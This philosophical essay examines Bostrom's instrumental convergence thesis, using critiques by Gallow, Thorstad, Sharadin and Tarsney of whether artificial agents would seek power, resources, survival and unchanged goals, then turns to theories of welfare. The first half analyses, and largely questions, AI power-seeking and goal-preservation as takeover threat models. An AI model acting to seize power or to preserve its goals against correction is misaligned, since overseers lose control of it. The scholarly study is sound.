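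In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom claims that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His main concern is artificial agents far more intelligent than people, whose final goals might be very hard to guess. If the thesis is true, we can predict some of their conduct without knowing those goals.

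Intelligence is supposed to connect the two halves of the thesis, because an agent that reasons better is more likely to recognise what would help it. But recognising that something would help is not always enough to make it a goal, as some of Bostrom's own qualifications show. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent that can't easily turn raw materials into anything useful may not find it worth gathering more.

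### Having something and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for an agent to *have* and the claim that it would probably be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. He grants that the first is plausible for some items on the list, but denies that the second follows. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. He warns that people who say an agent "will be incentivised" to get something often slide from one claim to the other.

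Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws nearly the same distinction, between "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit". He stresses that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If the money would be worth 30 to him and the harm of the robbery counts as a loss of 100, robbing the bank has a net value of −70.

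Agents can also pursue the same thing to different degrees. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people would rob a bank for money and very few want to rule the world. An argument that artificial agents will permanently disempower humanity therefore has to show that many agents would pursue power to that extreme. This is a much stronger claim than that they would pursue some power.

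Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims to know nothing about the agent's desires can't assume that the drawbacks are small. This is persuasive for drawbacks such as disliking the work, but less persuasive for the time and materials required, because a more capable agent can usually get the same result with less of both, whatever it wants.

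A rational agent will take a useful means if it knows about the means, can take it, and has no better plan. Showing that the means is useful establishes none of these conditions. The man with the infected wound in 1500 did not know about penicillin. A short basketball player knows that being taller would help him, but he can't make himself taller. Thorstad knows about the bank and, we are supposing, could get away with robbing it, but he has better plans once we count everything he cares about.

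### A useful boat left on the shore

Suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut before dark and cares about nothing else. If she stays where she is, there is a 0.2 chance that a ranger will drive past and take her there. If she rows across the lake in a boat she has found, her chance of arriving in time is 0.6. If she walks around the lake, it is 0.8. The boat is useful, because rowing would triple her chance compared with staying put. She knows about it and is free to take it, but if she is rational, she will walk instead.

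This case is awkward for the idealised criterion. If reaching the hut is worth 100 to the hiker, and we compare rowing with doing nothing, as we did for Mara's supplement, then rowing is worth (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 = 40. That is above a threshold of 1, so the criterion counts rowing across as one of her goals. Yet she knows all the relevant chances and has decided not to row. On this version of the criterion, even a fully informed agent can have a goal that it rationally declines to pursue.

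A defender could instead compare each plan with the best alternative. Rowing is then worth (0.6 − 0.8) × 100 = −20 and is not a goal, while walking is worth 20 and is a goal. But being useful is then not enough to make something a goal, because it also matters what else the agent could do. If Mara could choose a remedy that worked better and could not be combined with the supplement, the supplement would not be one of her goals.

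The case also separates using a resource from having it available. With the path open, having the boat available adds nothing to the hiker's prospects, because her best chance is 0.8 either way. But suppose she has to decide whether to hire a boat before she finds out whether a landslide has blocked the path, and the chance of this is one half. If the path is blocked, she can only row or wait for the ranger. Her chance of reaching the hut is then

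without the boat: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5
with the boat: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

Hiring the boat is worth 20 to her, so she should hire it unless it costs her more than that or another precaution is better. Cases like this favour Bostrom's inference most. Agents often don't know which of their plans will work, and money, tools and time are useful for many different plans. The inference still depends on what the agent must give up to get the resource and what the alternatives are.

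### What it is to promote a goal

Whether the boat helps the hiker depends on what we compare rowing with. Sharadin argues that whether an action *promotes* a goal always depends on such a comparison. On a common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline does. Finding a baseline that works in every case is difficult.

*Doing nothing* does not work as the baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie will get a job he has applied for only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing surely promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. *Not doing the action in question* fails as a baseline too. Suppose that writing to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and that if he didn't write to one he would write to the other. Writing to the head of department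 then makes no difference to his chance of success, although it guarantees him the job.

A third baseline is the chance of success just before the action. Artie now wants tenure, and his chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes occasionally and 0.001 if he never publishes. He will very probably publish regularly, so his chance before he decides is about 0.91. By this baseline, publishing occasionally would work against his goal, because it would lower his chance from 0.91 to 0.75. But it would still give him a far better chance than never publishing.

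Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Rowing promotes the hiker's goal of reaching the hut compared with waiting, but not compared with walking.

Sharadin then asks what alternative Bostrom is comparing vast resources with. Acquiring vast resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this matters only to an agent that has to choose between those two options. It would be more alarming if acquiring vast resources *rather than moderate ones* promoted almost any goal, but Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

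Bostrom considers the similarly modest goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. An agent with this goal could use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check would make success slightly more certain, so if acquiring resources had no drawbacks and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never stop acquiring them. A million dollars might likewise help someone get gum if the first shop had sold out. But if acquiring resources has any drawbacks, a tiny increase in the chance of success may not be worth it. For modest goals, the disagreement is therefore largely about those drawbacks.

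Some goals are open-ended, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and an agent could always use more resources to pursue them. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that *trying* to acquire vast resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones and can fail more disastrously, so trying might not make the agent more likely to achieve its goal, even when having the resources would.

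This does not rule out Bostrom's conclusion. A rational agent compares all its options, and pursuing vast resources might be better than every alternative. But to show this, we would have to say what the alternatives are and how likely each is to succeed.

On a different account of promotion, an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the world the agent wants. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach gets closer to its goal with each grain it counts. Gathering resources doesn't make the world more like one in which the grains have been counted, so it doesn't promote the goal. But this account has trouble with ordinary means. Mara's supplement would presumably promote her health by making it more likely, even before it affected her body. Sharadin notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question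 of what to compare the action with.

### Agents with randomly chosen desires

We could also ask how often a means would be worth pursuing if we knew nothing about what the agent wanted. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every complete way the world could be, or *world*. He supposes her desires are chosen at random, under three assumptions. First, we expect her to like each world equally. Second, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it. Third, learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes any others.

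Given these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when she has three or more options, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow calls a means convergent, in a weak sense, if her chance of choosing it from *n* options is greater than 1/*n*. He finds three biases.

The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers for the different worlds follow the same normal distribution, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to

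√(sum of the squares of the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to).

This is 1 for an act that is certain to lead to one world. For an act with four equally likely results, it is √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, because good and bad results tend to cancel out. The expected utility of the certain act is therefore more likely to be very high or very low. If Sia has one certain act and two acts with four equally likely results each, and no two acts share a result, she will choose the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

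Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or acquire new desires that will make her choose *a*. She may care about the change itself, so getting *a* with her old desires and getting it with her new ones are different worlds. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she likes better. If she changes them, she gets a third. If the values she places on the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the best world is one of the first two, and she keeps her desires, two times in three.

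The remaining bias favours acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia ten prizes, one per day, and ends when she takes one. On the first day, she compares that day's prize with the best of the other nine. If the values she places on the ten prizes all come from the same distribution, she will wait nine times in ten.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, better reasoning, technology or resources. Sia, his hypothetical agent, may leave more to chance if she improves her own reasoning, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. A bias toward having further choices also differs from a bias toward staying alive. It would favour playing Russian roulette if Sia faced more choices whenever she survived, while the safe option ended the game. Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name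 a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

The assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent is questionable. Agents usually care about features that many worlds share. Someone who wants a rose garden wants it whether or not it rains next Tuesday, so learning that they like one world with roses is evidence that they like others. Independence rules this out, and it makes control over a single feature look almost worthless. Suppose one act guarantees roses and another guarantees none, but each leaves everything else to chance among a thousand equally likely worlds. The spread in each act's expected utility is then √(1/1000), or about 0.03, times the spread for a single world, so Sia will nearly always be close to indifferent between the two acts. But resources are useful mainly because they help agents control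 particular features of the world while leaving most others alone.

Assuming independence means guessing that there is no pattern in what Sia cares about. Gallow could reply that any other assumption requires a guess about what she cares about, but the same objection applies to independence.

His result about pairs of acts also needs careful interpretation when the acts are whole plans. Suppose Sia is equally likely to choose any of ten plans, and nine of them begin with gathering tools. There is then a 90% chance that she will begin by gathering tools. Gallow recognises this effect, which produces the bias toward further choices in agents that commit to a whole plan in advance. But he doubts that resources or power always lead to more choices. For example, getting rid of all other agents might leave Sia with fewer decisions, because other agents often force decisions on her.

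### Power as a wider range of prospects

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is right about the claim that most agents would seek power. He assumes that rearranging the same utilities among outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that the distribution doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. This doesn't fully answer the objection about roses, because if every rearrangement is equally likely, similar outcomes are no more likely to have similar utilities than dissimilar ones.

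A *lottery*, in this framework, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can be defined precisely in several ways, and for each one Tarsney proves a result about an agent that has random utilities and must choose between two positions, A and B.

| How A gives more power than B | What the agent does |
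|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Is more likely to choose A than B |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Is certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B would if we swapped some outcomes, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction after such a swap | Is more likely to choose A than B |

The last two rows allow for agents that have power over different outcomes. For example, a mayor and a bishop might be equally powerful but control different things.

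The second row gives the strongest result. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can give each outcome any probability from 0.2 to 0.6, as long as the three add up to 1. In position B, the range is only 0.3 to 0.4. If the agent wants just one of the outcomes, its best chance of getting it is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. If it likes two outcomes equally and wants to avoid the third, its best chance of getting one of the two is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. So A is better whatever the agent wants.

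The agent would even take some risk to get into position A. Suppose a satisfactory outcome is worth 1, and trying to reach A carries a probability *r* of ending up with the worst outcome, which is worth 0. An agent that wants only one outcome should try if (1 − *r*) × 0.6 > 0.4, which means *r* is less than one third. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome should try only if (1 − *r*) × 0.8 > 0.7, which means *r* is less than one eighth. Both agents want more power, but how much they will risk for it depends on their final goals.

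Tarsney argues that these results partly support the more specific items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it. If it were alive, it could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never takes lotteries away, because the agent can ignore it. The argument for money and energy is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that having more of them would help with every end.

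The results connect usefulness with pursuit by adding conditions that Bostrom's inference left out. They assume that the agent knows which lotteries each position offers, can move to either position, and has no third option. Even the definitions of power seldom fit real choices, because most actions make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney also proves that no way of ranking *all* positions by power can predict which one an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose.

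His proof compares the power to prevent an outcome with the power to promote one. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of one third. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that is satisfied with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should choose the first position, where it can eliminate the fourth and be certain of satisfaction. The second would give it at best a five-sixths chance. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should choose the second position, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third. Unless we know which sort of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose.

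Some agents may also dislike seeking power itself. Tarsney thinks that if this dislike can outweigh any benefit, no means is certain to attract every agent. He suggests that agents might still tend to prefer more power on average, since for all we know they are as likely to be drawn to seeking power as to dislike it.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. Almost any agent would find this tempting, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world of many competing agents, seeking power usually carries serious risks and may rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney concedes that in such a world, knowing that power is useful for most goals may not help us much to predict what agents will do.

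## Can something be good for an agent that would never value it?

Money, power and Mara's supplement are useful to an agent because of what they lead to. Close friendship is a harder case, because Mara would value it at 0 even with full information and it does nothing for her health. If it is good for her, it must be good for its own sake.

"Good for her" refers here to her welfare. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) describes this kind of value as what people seek for themselves when they act in their own interest, and for others when they try to benefit them. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) distinguishes welfare from the worth of a life. A man who sacrifices his welfare for other people may have a more admirable life because of it, even though his life goes worse for him. So showing that having friends would make Mara a warmer or more admirable person isn't enough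 to show that friendship would be good for her.

### What different theories imply about Mara

Some theories of welfare count only a person's actual attitudes. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple version. On his view, getting something you want for its own sake is good for you in proportion to how much you want it, failing to get it is bad for you to the same degree, and your welfare is the total. If we treat Mara's figures as the strengths of her desires, being healthy and hearing birdsong give her a welfare of 100.5, and a close friend would add nothing to it.

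Theories that count informed attitudes give the same result. Unlike Lonnie with his glass of milk, Mara isn't missing any information about friendship.

Objective-list theories imply that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. A typical list includes knowledge, friendship, play, aesthetic experience and happiness. If friendship is on the list, Mara is missing something good. Critics complain that a list doesn't explain why the things on it are good for anyone.

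The philosopher Richard Kraut's explanation is that flourishing is good for a living thing, and that humans flourish by developing their natural powers, including social and emotional ones, and enjoying their use. On this view, Mara has left part of her nature undeveloped. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, doubts that theories which reduce welfare to the development of human capacities explain the list. He argues that they produce a plausible list only if their defenders have used such a list to shape the theory, and that otherwise they do not even account well for achievement and knowledge. For example, a mathematician whose long proof contains an undetected mistake may have exercised the same powers as one whose proof is sound.

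Hybrid theories combine attitudes with other conditions. Some count a thing as good for a person only if it has value of its own and the person wants or enjoys it. Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, proposes that either condition is enough, so a person can make a thing good for themselves by caring about it, and things with value of their own are good for them even if they don't care.

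| Theory | What is good for a person | Is close friendship good for Mara? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Only as a source of pleasure |
| Actual-desire theory | Getting what they want for its own sake | No |
| Informed-desire theory | Getting what they would want if informed | No |
| Objective-list theory | Whatever is on the list | Yes, if friendship is on it |
| Kraut's theory | Developing and enjoying their natural powers | Yes, if she would enjoy it |
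| Hybrid theory requiring both conditions | Valuable things that they want or enjoy | Only if she would enjoy it |
| Van Weelden's theory | What they care about, and what has value of its own | Yes, if friendship has value of its own |

### Railton's resonance constraint

Many people who deny that friendship could be good for Mara rely on the *resonance constraint*, which Railton expressed in *Facts and Values* (1986). He wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected with something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), Raibley describes the constraint as widely accepted and uses it against objective-list theories, which appear to violate it.

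What the constraint excludes depends on what "rational" means. If indifference to friendship were irrational, a rational version of Mara would value friendship, and the constraint would not exclude it. But an objective-list theorist could then call indifference to anything on the list irrational, and the constraint would exclude nothing on it.

Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* examines the constraint through the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames and demeans her. It would be wrong to insist that these things are intrinsically good for her anyway. Dale Dorsey offers a precise condition that would rule this out: a thing is good for someone only if they have the right sort of valuing attitude toward it.

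Fanciullo thinks Dorsey's condition excludes too much. Someone could spend their whole life enjoying food, dancing, reading and games without ever valuing enjoyment. If enjoyment is the only thing that could have been good for them, Dorsey's condition implies that their life was no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. Infants, cats and dogs are also a problem, because they probably can't value anything in the demanding sense that many philosophers have in mind, yet an infant's happiness is surely good for it.

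Fanciullo still defends Railton's thought, but he changes the condition in two ways. He requires *affective engagement*, a positive feeling such as enjoyment, liking or enthusiasm, instead of valuing. He also doesn't require the feeling to be about the good itself. On his *Engagement Constraint*, a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if having it involves positive feelings in connection with it. Pleasure meets this condition because having pleasure involves feeling it, whether or not the person has a favourable attitude toward pleasure in general.

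He considers requiring only that the person be motivated to get the thing, but rejects this because of an example by Warren Quinn. Radio Man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or enjoy flipping switches, and he sees nothing good in what he does. Getting a radio to play doesn't seem to make him better off. If he longed to turn radios on and was thrilled when he did, it would be much more plausible that turning them on was good for him.

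Fanciullo also describes a person who does not value friendship but has had friends and felt joy, camaraderie and affection with them. He thinks it would not be alienating to tell this person that the friendships were good for them. Mara's example leaves open whether she would enjoy a friend's company once she had it. If she would, Fanciullo's constraint allows friendship to be good for her, even if neither the friendship nor the enjoyment would matter to her beforehand, however much she knew. If she would feel nothing, the constraint rules this out. But Fanciullo holds that friendship necessarily involves feelings for the other person, so in that case it is doubtful that she could have friends at all, rather than just regular visitors.

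In the broad sense of "value" used here, enjoying a friend's company is already a favourable attitude. If Mara enjoyed it, she would value something about the friendship while she had it, even if she never came to value friendship. Dorsey and Fanciullo therefore disagree partly about how much an attitude must involve to count for a person's welfare. Both deny that something can be good for a person if it produces no favourable attitude in them at all.

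An objective-list theorist can reject even Fanciullo's weaker constraint. Ann's case supports the constraint less than it seems to, because a manipulative family and a demeaning religion are harmful, and no sensible list would include them. A fairer test would be a kind family that she felt nothing for. Such a family would still plausibly do her little good, but it is less obvious that the opposite view of her welfare would be intolerable.

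Scanlon gives another reason to doubt that goods depend on attitudes. Suppose that if you fully appreciated how speaking French would change your life, you would want to learn it. Learning French is good for you because of the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking it, and your desire would only be a response to them. If the same is true of friendship, Mara's failure to respond need not make friendship any less good for her. But the enjoyment of speaking French itself depends on how a person feels when speaking it. Scanlon's example shows that the informed desire may not be what makes learning French good, but it doesn't show that learning French would be good for someone who got no enjoyment from it.

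### Newborns

People can benefit a newborn long before it can value anything reflectively. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin uses this to argue against theories he calls *sophisticated*, on which a thing is good for someone only if they relate to it in a way that takes considerable mental sophistication. For example, a theory is sophisticated if it requires the person to value the thing and holds that valuing it requires believing that it is good. *Simple* theories, such as hedonism or the theory that welfare consists in satisfied desires, require only the capacity for pleasure or desire.

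Defenders of a sophisticated theory can say that it applies only to those with the capacities it mentions. Lin replies by following an infant, Baby, as he grows up. Suppose that hedonism is true of newborns and that Baby has 10 units of pleasure a day and no pain. One day he acquires the capacity to value things, but he doesn't use it for several weeks, and his pleasures stay the same. If the sophisticated theory now applies to him, his welfare drops from 10 to 0. It is hard to believe that merely gaining an ability could cause this drop, so Lin concludes that the sophisticated theory isn't true of adults either.

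Some subjectivists, who hold that welfare depends on attitudes, allow it to depend on different attitudes for different people. An unpublished draft, *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, proposes that a person's welfare depends on their judgements about what is good for them, or on their desires if they can't make such judgements. This view allows infants to have a welfare, but it also includes the kind of switch that Lin's argument relies on. Ishida considers versions of subjectivism that give partial weight to less sophisticated attitudes. If Baby's simple pleasures counted for half once he could value things, his welfare would drop from 10 to 5. That is less drastic, but gaining an ability would still make him worse off. The drop disappears only if simple attitudes keep their full weight and sophisticated ones add to them.

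This argument doesn't help to show that friendship is good for Mara, because newborns already have simple attitudes, such as liking warmth and milk and disliking pain. Their likings count as valuing in the broad sense. Lin himself concludes that the correct theory is a simple one, such as hedonism. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), he goes further, using newborns to argue against nearly every existing version of subjectivism, including ones that require only simple attitudes. But the example of Baby does not show that something can be good for a creature that has no favourable response to it.

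Something can benefit an infant without making it feel better at the time. An operation to save a newborn's sight may cause it nothing but discomfort for a month. But the child will later enjoy seeing and want to see many things, so a subjectivist can count the operation as a means to what the child will value. If Mara never comes to care about friendship, a subjectivist cannot count it as good for her in this way.

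### Deprivation and depression

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who have long been deprived may learn to want very little. Someone who has never had enough food, schooling or freedom may stop wishing for what seems out of reach and say they are content, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are doing well.

Heathwood's simple theory shows how the problem arises. Suppose a woman wants five things, each with a strength of 10, and can get only one. The theory puts her welfare at 10 − 40 = −30. If she stops wanting the other four, her welfare rises to 10, although she has no more than before.

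A defender can answer that she would have been even better off with more opportunities. If she had kept all five desires and satisfied them, her welfare would have been 50. Heathwood similarly replies to the complaint that some people have poorly cultivated desires by arguing that another set of desires within their reach would have brought them more satisfaction overall. Defenders of a theory based on informed attitudes can also reply that the woman might want schooling again if she knew what it was like.

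Both replies explain why the deprived woman is badly off without appealing to goods she would never value. They also allow that it could be good for Mara to become someone who values friendship, even if having a friend while she remained indifferent would do nothing for her. If she could come to give friendship a value of 50 and then made a close friend, her welfare might be 150.5 rather than 100.5.

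Even full information may not revive the deprived woman's wish for schooling. An objective-list theorist can still say that schooling is good for her, but a subjectivist who wants to say so has to appeal to what she would want if she were both informed and free of the effects of deprivation. The subjectivist must then explain why deprivation distorts her attitudes when an upbringing that made someone love music does not distort theirs. The most obvious explanation is that deprivation keeps people from seeing what is good for them, but this assumes that things can be good for people independently of their attitudes, which the subjectivist denies.

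Sen measures how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy and taking part in social life. By this measure, a woman with no schooling and poor health is badly off even if she is contented. Scanlon points out that Sen intended the measure to capture what people can claim from one another as a matter of justice, not what makes a life better from the point of view of the person living it. So one can accept what Sen and Nussbaum conclude about public policy and remain undecided about whether friendship would be good for Mara.

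Severe depression is a harder case for theories based on informed attitudes, because the problem may not be ignorance. Suppose a depressed man's sister visits him every Sunday. He remembers how much he used to enjoy her company and he reasons well, but he no longer wants her visits or feels anything when she comes. Most of us would still think the visits were good for him.

One reason to think the visits are good for him is that they may help him recover or that he may be glad of them later. If he will never recover and the visits have no effect on him, it is less clear that they do him any good. Fanciullo's constraint implies that they don't, though regaining the ability to enjoy them would benefit him greatly. This description of what is sad about depression seems right to me only if his present wishes don't settle what is good for him, since he may not want to recover either.

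The case therefore counts against relying on what a person wants at a particular time, informed or not, to determine what is good for them. It gives less support to the claim that something can be good for a person who would never respond to it.

### The man who counts grass

John Rawls imagined a man whose only wish is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. If he counts all day and never tires of it, theories based on desire imply that his life is going very well for him. Many people find this hard to accept.

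Heathwood accepts it. He agrees that something is wrong with the man's life, but thinks we are judging it by standards other than welfare, such as excellence, dignity or achievement, which we also want for ourselves and the people we love. He adds that we would probably harm the man by stopping him from counting, which suggests counting is good for him.

The unease about this case comes from two judgements. One is that counting grass does the man little good, however much he wants it. The other is that he would be better off with things he doesn't want, such as friends or knowledge. Only the second bears on Mara. Someone who accepts Van Weelden's theory can reject the first and keep the second, because the man's caring about counting makes it good for him, but other things may be good for him too.

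Heathwood's reply is convincing about excellence and dignity but less so about friendship, because we feel sorry for a man with no friends and don't merely think that his life is unimpressive. We usually assume, though, that such a man is lonely. If Mara never feels lonely, it is much less clear that there is anything to pity.

### Reaching every goal and still faring badly

None of these arguments proves that friendship is good for Mara. If it is, she could be healthy, hear birdsong every morning and have everything she wants for its own sake, yet lack something that might matter more to her welfare than health or birdsong. An agent could then achieve all its goals and still fare badly. This would also be true if the idealised criterion determined its goals, because even an informed Mara would not value friendship.

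We therefore could not define "good for an agent" as "a goal of that agent", because some goods would not be goals. Even if there are no unvalued goods, the definition fails because some goals are not good for the agent who has them, as the case of the mother who died saving her son shows. Heathwood describes another case, from Kraut, in which a man who feels guilty about past crimes seeks a hard, boring job to punish himself. He gets the job and is miserable.

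Desire theorists have tried to exclude goals like the mother's. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit describes a *Success Theory*, which counts only a person's preferences about their own life. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that they desire it *for their own sake*. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his, even if he wants it equally strongly in both cases. Barrett takes this difference to be a basic feature of desires, which he writes as

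D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*): agent *A* desires that *x* be the case, with strength *s*, for the sake of *t*.

The mother wants her son to live, and she wants this for his sake, so *t* is the son, and his survival doesn't count toward her welfare. This result is sensible, but it requires separating the goals an agent has for its own sake from those it has for others, and none of the criteria for goals does that. It also leaves friendship out of Mara's good, because she doesn't want it for anyone's sake.

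There may even be agents that have goals but no welfare. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* argues that an agent can be autonomous without having a life that can go well or badly for it. Fanciullo discusses David Chalmers's "Vulcans", imaginary beings with serious intellectual and moral goals but no feelings. He compares their goals to Radio Man's and doubts that anything could be good for them in the way things are good for us. If he is right, a Vulcan could prove a theorem after a century of work and be no better off.

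### Is achieving a goal good in itself?

Achieving a goal might still add something to your welfare simply because it is your goal. Keller (2004) contrasts several views about this. On the *Instrumental View*, achieving a goal is good for you only if its object would be good for you for independent reasons. A hedonist, for example, would say that achieving your goal of living happily is good for you, because a happy life is pleasant, but that achieving your goal of eating a bowlful of gravel is not.

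The Instrumental View has an awkward consequence for important projects. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives the example of trying to find out how and why a small child disappeared. Suppose two fathers spend years on this, and both die believing they have the answer, but only one is right. If their lives felt the same from the inside, hedonists must say that the two lives were equally good for the men who lived them.

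Keller defends the *Unrestricted View*, on which achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is crazy, self-destructive or immoral. He agrees that if your goal were to eat gravel, you would be better off overall if you never achieved it. If achieving it raised your welfare by 2 and the damage to your stomach reduced it by 50, you would be 48 worse off.

Scanlon's view is more restrictive. He thinks succeeding in one's aims makes one's life better if the aims are *rational*, meaning that nothing about them gives the person good reason to revise or abandon them. No one can pursue everything worthwhile, so people have to choose, and Scanlon thinks success in something matters to a person's life partly because they have made it their aim. He uses "aim" broadly, so a man can have the aim of being a good son without ever having decided on it.

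This explains cases that are difficult for desire theories. Fulfilling a wish that a distant star contain certain elements normally has nothing to do with how well a person's life is going, but it may matter a great deal to an astronomer who has spent her life on a theory about the star. If you admire a stranger and hope she succeeds, your hope may be fully informed, yet her success doesn't make your life better. Raibley reaches a similar result by requiring people to play an active part in realising their values.

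Scanlon also considers aims that people have given up. Suppose a man spends years building a political movement, wrongly decides that it is worthless and leaves. If the movement later does great good, Scanlon is inclined to say that this makes the man's life better, although he no longer cares about it. On this view, something can affect a person's welfare in this way only if they valued it at some point, but they need not value it now or ever again.

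If achieving our goals is good for us, it seems we should adopt as many easy goals as possible, such as blinking a thousand times. Scanlon answers that such aims are not rational, because the ease of achieving something isn't normally a good reason to make it one's aim. Keller's view doesn't exclude irrational aims, but a defender could follow Raibley, who makes the benefit of realising a value proportional to its importance to the person, so that blinking would bring almost no benefit.

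Keller's and Scanlon's views differ on Mara's marathon. On Keller's view, finishing it is good for her in one respect, even though the training harms her health. If finishing added 4 to her well-being and the harm to her health subtracted 10, she would be 6 worse off. On Scanlon's view, finishing probably adds nothing, because she runs only for her health and has good reason to stop.

On both views, it matters what she is actually aiming at. Suppose her baker has been secretly putting the supplement in her bread. On the idealised criterion, taking the supplement is one of her goals, so she has been achieving it every morning at breakfast. Her health is better for it, but it would be strange to say that she also benefits from having achieved a goal. Scanlon distinguishes aims that a person would have good reason to have from aims that they actually have. He relies on the second kind because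 only with those does it matter that the person has adopted the aim.

Neither philosopher's view implies that only goals are good for people. For Scanlon, success in one's aims makes a life better, but so do other things, such as the quality of one's experience. On his account, Mara might succeed in every rational aim she has, yet her life would have been better if she had also made a friend whose company she enjoyed.
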